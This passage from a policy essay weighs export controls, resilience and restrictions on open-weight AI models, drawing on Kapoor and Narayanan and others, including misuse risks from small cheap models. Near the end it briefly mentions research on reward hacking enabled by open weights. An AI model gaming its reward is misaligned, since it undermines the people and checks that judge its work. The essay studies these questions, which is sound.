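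Limits on computing can reduce the number of attacks more easily than they can prevent any particular one. One working exploit may be enough to do serious damage, and most criminals can afford $1,000. At the average price that Chung and Du found, 18 H100s rent for about $59 an hour. Models that fit on a single consumer card can run at home, without a cloud company.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, compares AI with nuclear weapons, where controls are partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. They consider American export controls on chips a modest and defensible policy, but a poor way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because open-weight models follow the frontier within months. Their argument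 is convincing for the abilities of released models, but it applies less well to developers trying to build the next frontier model, who still need thousands of chips.

### Preparing for abilities that spread anyway

If controls delay the spread of AI capabilities by only months, society also has to cope with those capabilities once they arrive. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond making models safe and restricting access to them.

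The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests, for example, that governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing of hospitals, schools, power grids and small businesses, and reward people who report flaws in their software. To guard against biological attacks, they could improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders and track access to dangerous materials. These measures work the same way whether an attacker uses a closed model, an open model or no model, so cheaper training doesn't make them obsolete.

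Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a defence built on restricting access could collapse after a single breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train. PocketRL falls short of that because it still depends on a base model that cost far more to train. A similar saving in pretraining would be such a breakthrough, and developers already get more capability from the same amount of computation each year.

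Software security offers a precedent. Tools that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet, and they don't expect the transition with AI to be smooth either.

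Defences also take time to put in place, and attackers may act first. A software company can respond to exploits like GLM-5.3's by delivering updates faster, but a hospital with old equipment may be unable to install them for months. In biology, screening DNA orders protects people only if nearly every supplier does it.

Money is another obstacle. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that too few organisations invest in resilience because the benefits are spread thinly across everyone while a few organisations bear the costs. Mengesha proposes arrangements like those in nuclear safety and pandemic planning, in which organisations commit to a response in advance and share procedures for it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that American government is poor at this kind of work, which needs many agencies to cooperate. They think this explains why restrictions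 on AI companies look attractive, but they still think better policymaking is the sounder course.

### Do small open models add to the danger?

The clearest recent evidence on serious misuse concerns large open-weight models. GLM-5.3's exploits show that such models can do real harm in cybersecurity. The assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small, which are both very large, found no added risk compared with other open models, but their developer drew that conclusion. We can infer little from either result about a 7-billion-parameter model trained for $4.71.

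Indirect evidence suggests that the smallest models give attackers little help. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only about 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and Tina's reinforcement learning added less than 5 points. Small models are also unreliable on long tasks. Biological attacks depend on materials, equipment and practical skill that no language model supplies.

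This reassurance is temporary, because models that fit on one gaming graphics card trail the frontier by perhaps 6 to 12 months, and a search tool can make up for some of their missing knowledge. The danger from a cheap training run therefore depends much more on its base model than on the few dollars spent, and an assessment of small models from 2025 may not apply to those of 2027.

### Should governments restrict open weights?

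People who favour restrictions point out that a government can later allow a harmless model it delayed, but can't recall a dangerous one it allowed. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose argument Kapoor and Narayanan answer in their essay, believes that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Even a short delay can be useful. In April 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws. It gave a small group of organisations early access so that they could prepare their defences. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity, as the UK AI Security Institute estimates, defenders had until some time between August and November.

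Some people see openness as a protection against concentrated control of AI. Thinking Machines argues that without strong open models, a few companies would have most of the expertise, and everyone else would be less able to understand or govern the technology. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells services for customising open models. Open weights let outsiders inspect a model's biases, build their own defensive tools and run experiments like Biddulph and Carroll's on reward hacking.

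Kapoor and Narayanan also object that a government trying to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open weights and probably paid access, then extend the controls as each new ability became cheap. They point out that the American government tried to restrict encryption software but later gave up, and that such software now protects online banking. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop.

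The two sides are closer than they appear. Thinking Machines rejects indiscriminate release, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time. They disagree mainly over whether a government should be able to forbid a release after a bad test result, and whether a ban would help if developers in other countries published similar models anyway. A ban by one country would mostly affect its own developers. It would protect people only if it covered a model well ahead of the open alternatives, or if other governments did the same.

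The case for banning models of the size used in most few-dollar projects is weak. These models appear to add little to serious risks, students and safety researchers rely on them, and thousands of copies are already on private computers. The case is stronger for a large model that would give the public a dangerous ability for the first time. A mandatory outside test before the release of such a model would affect only a few developers a year, and everyone else could still fine-tune the models those developers publish.
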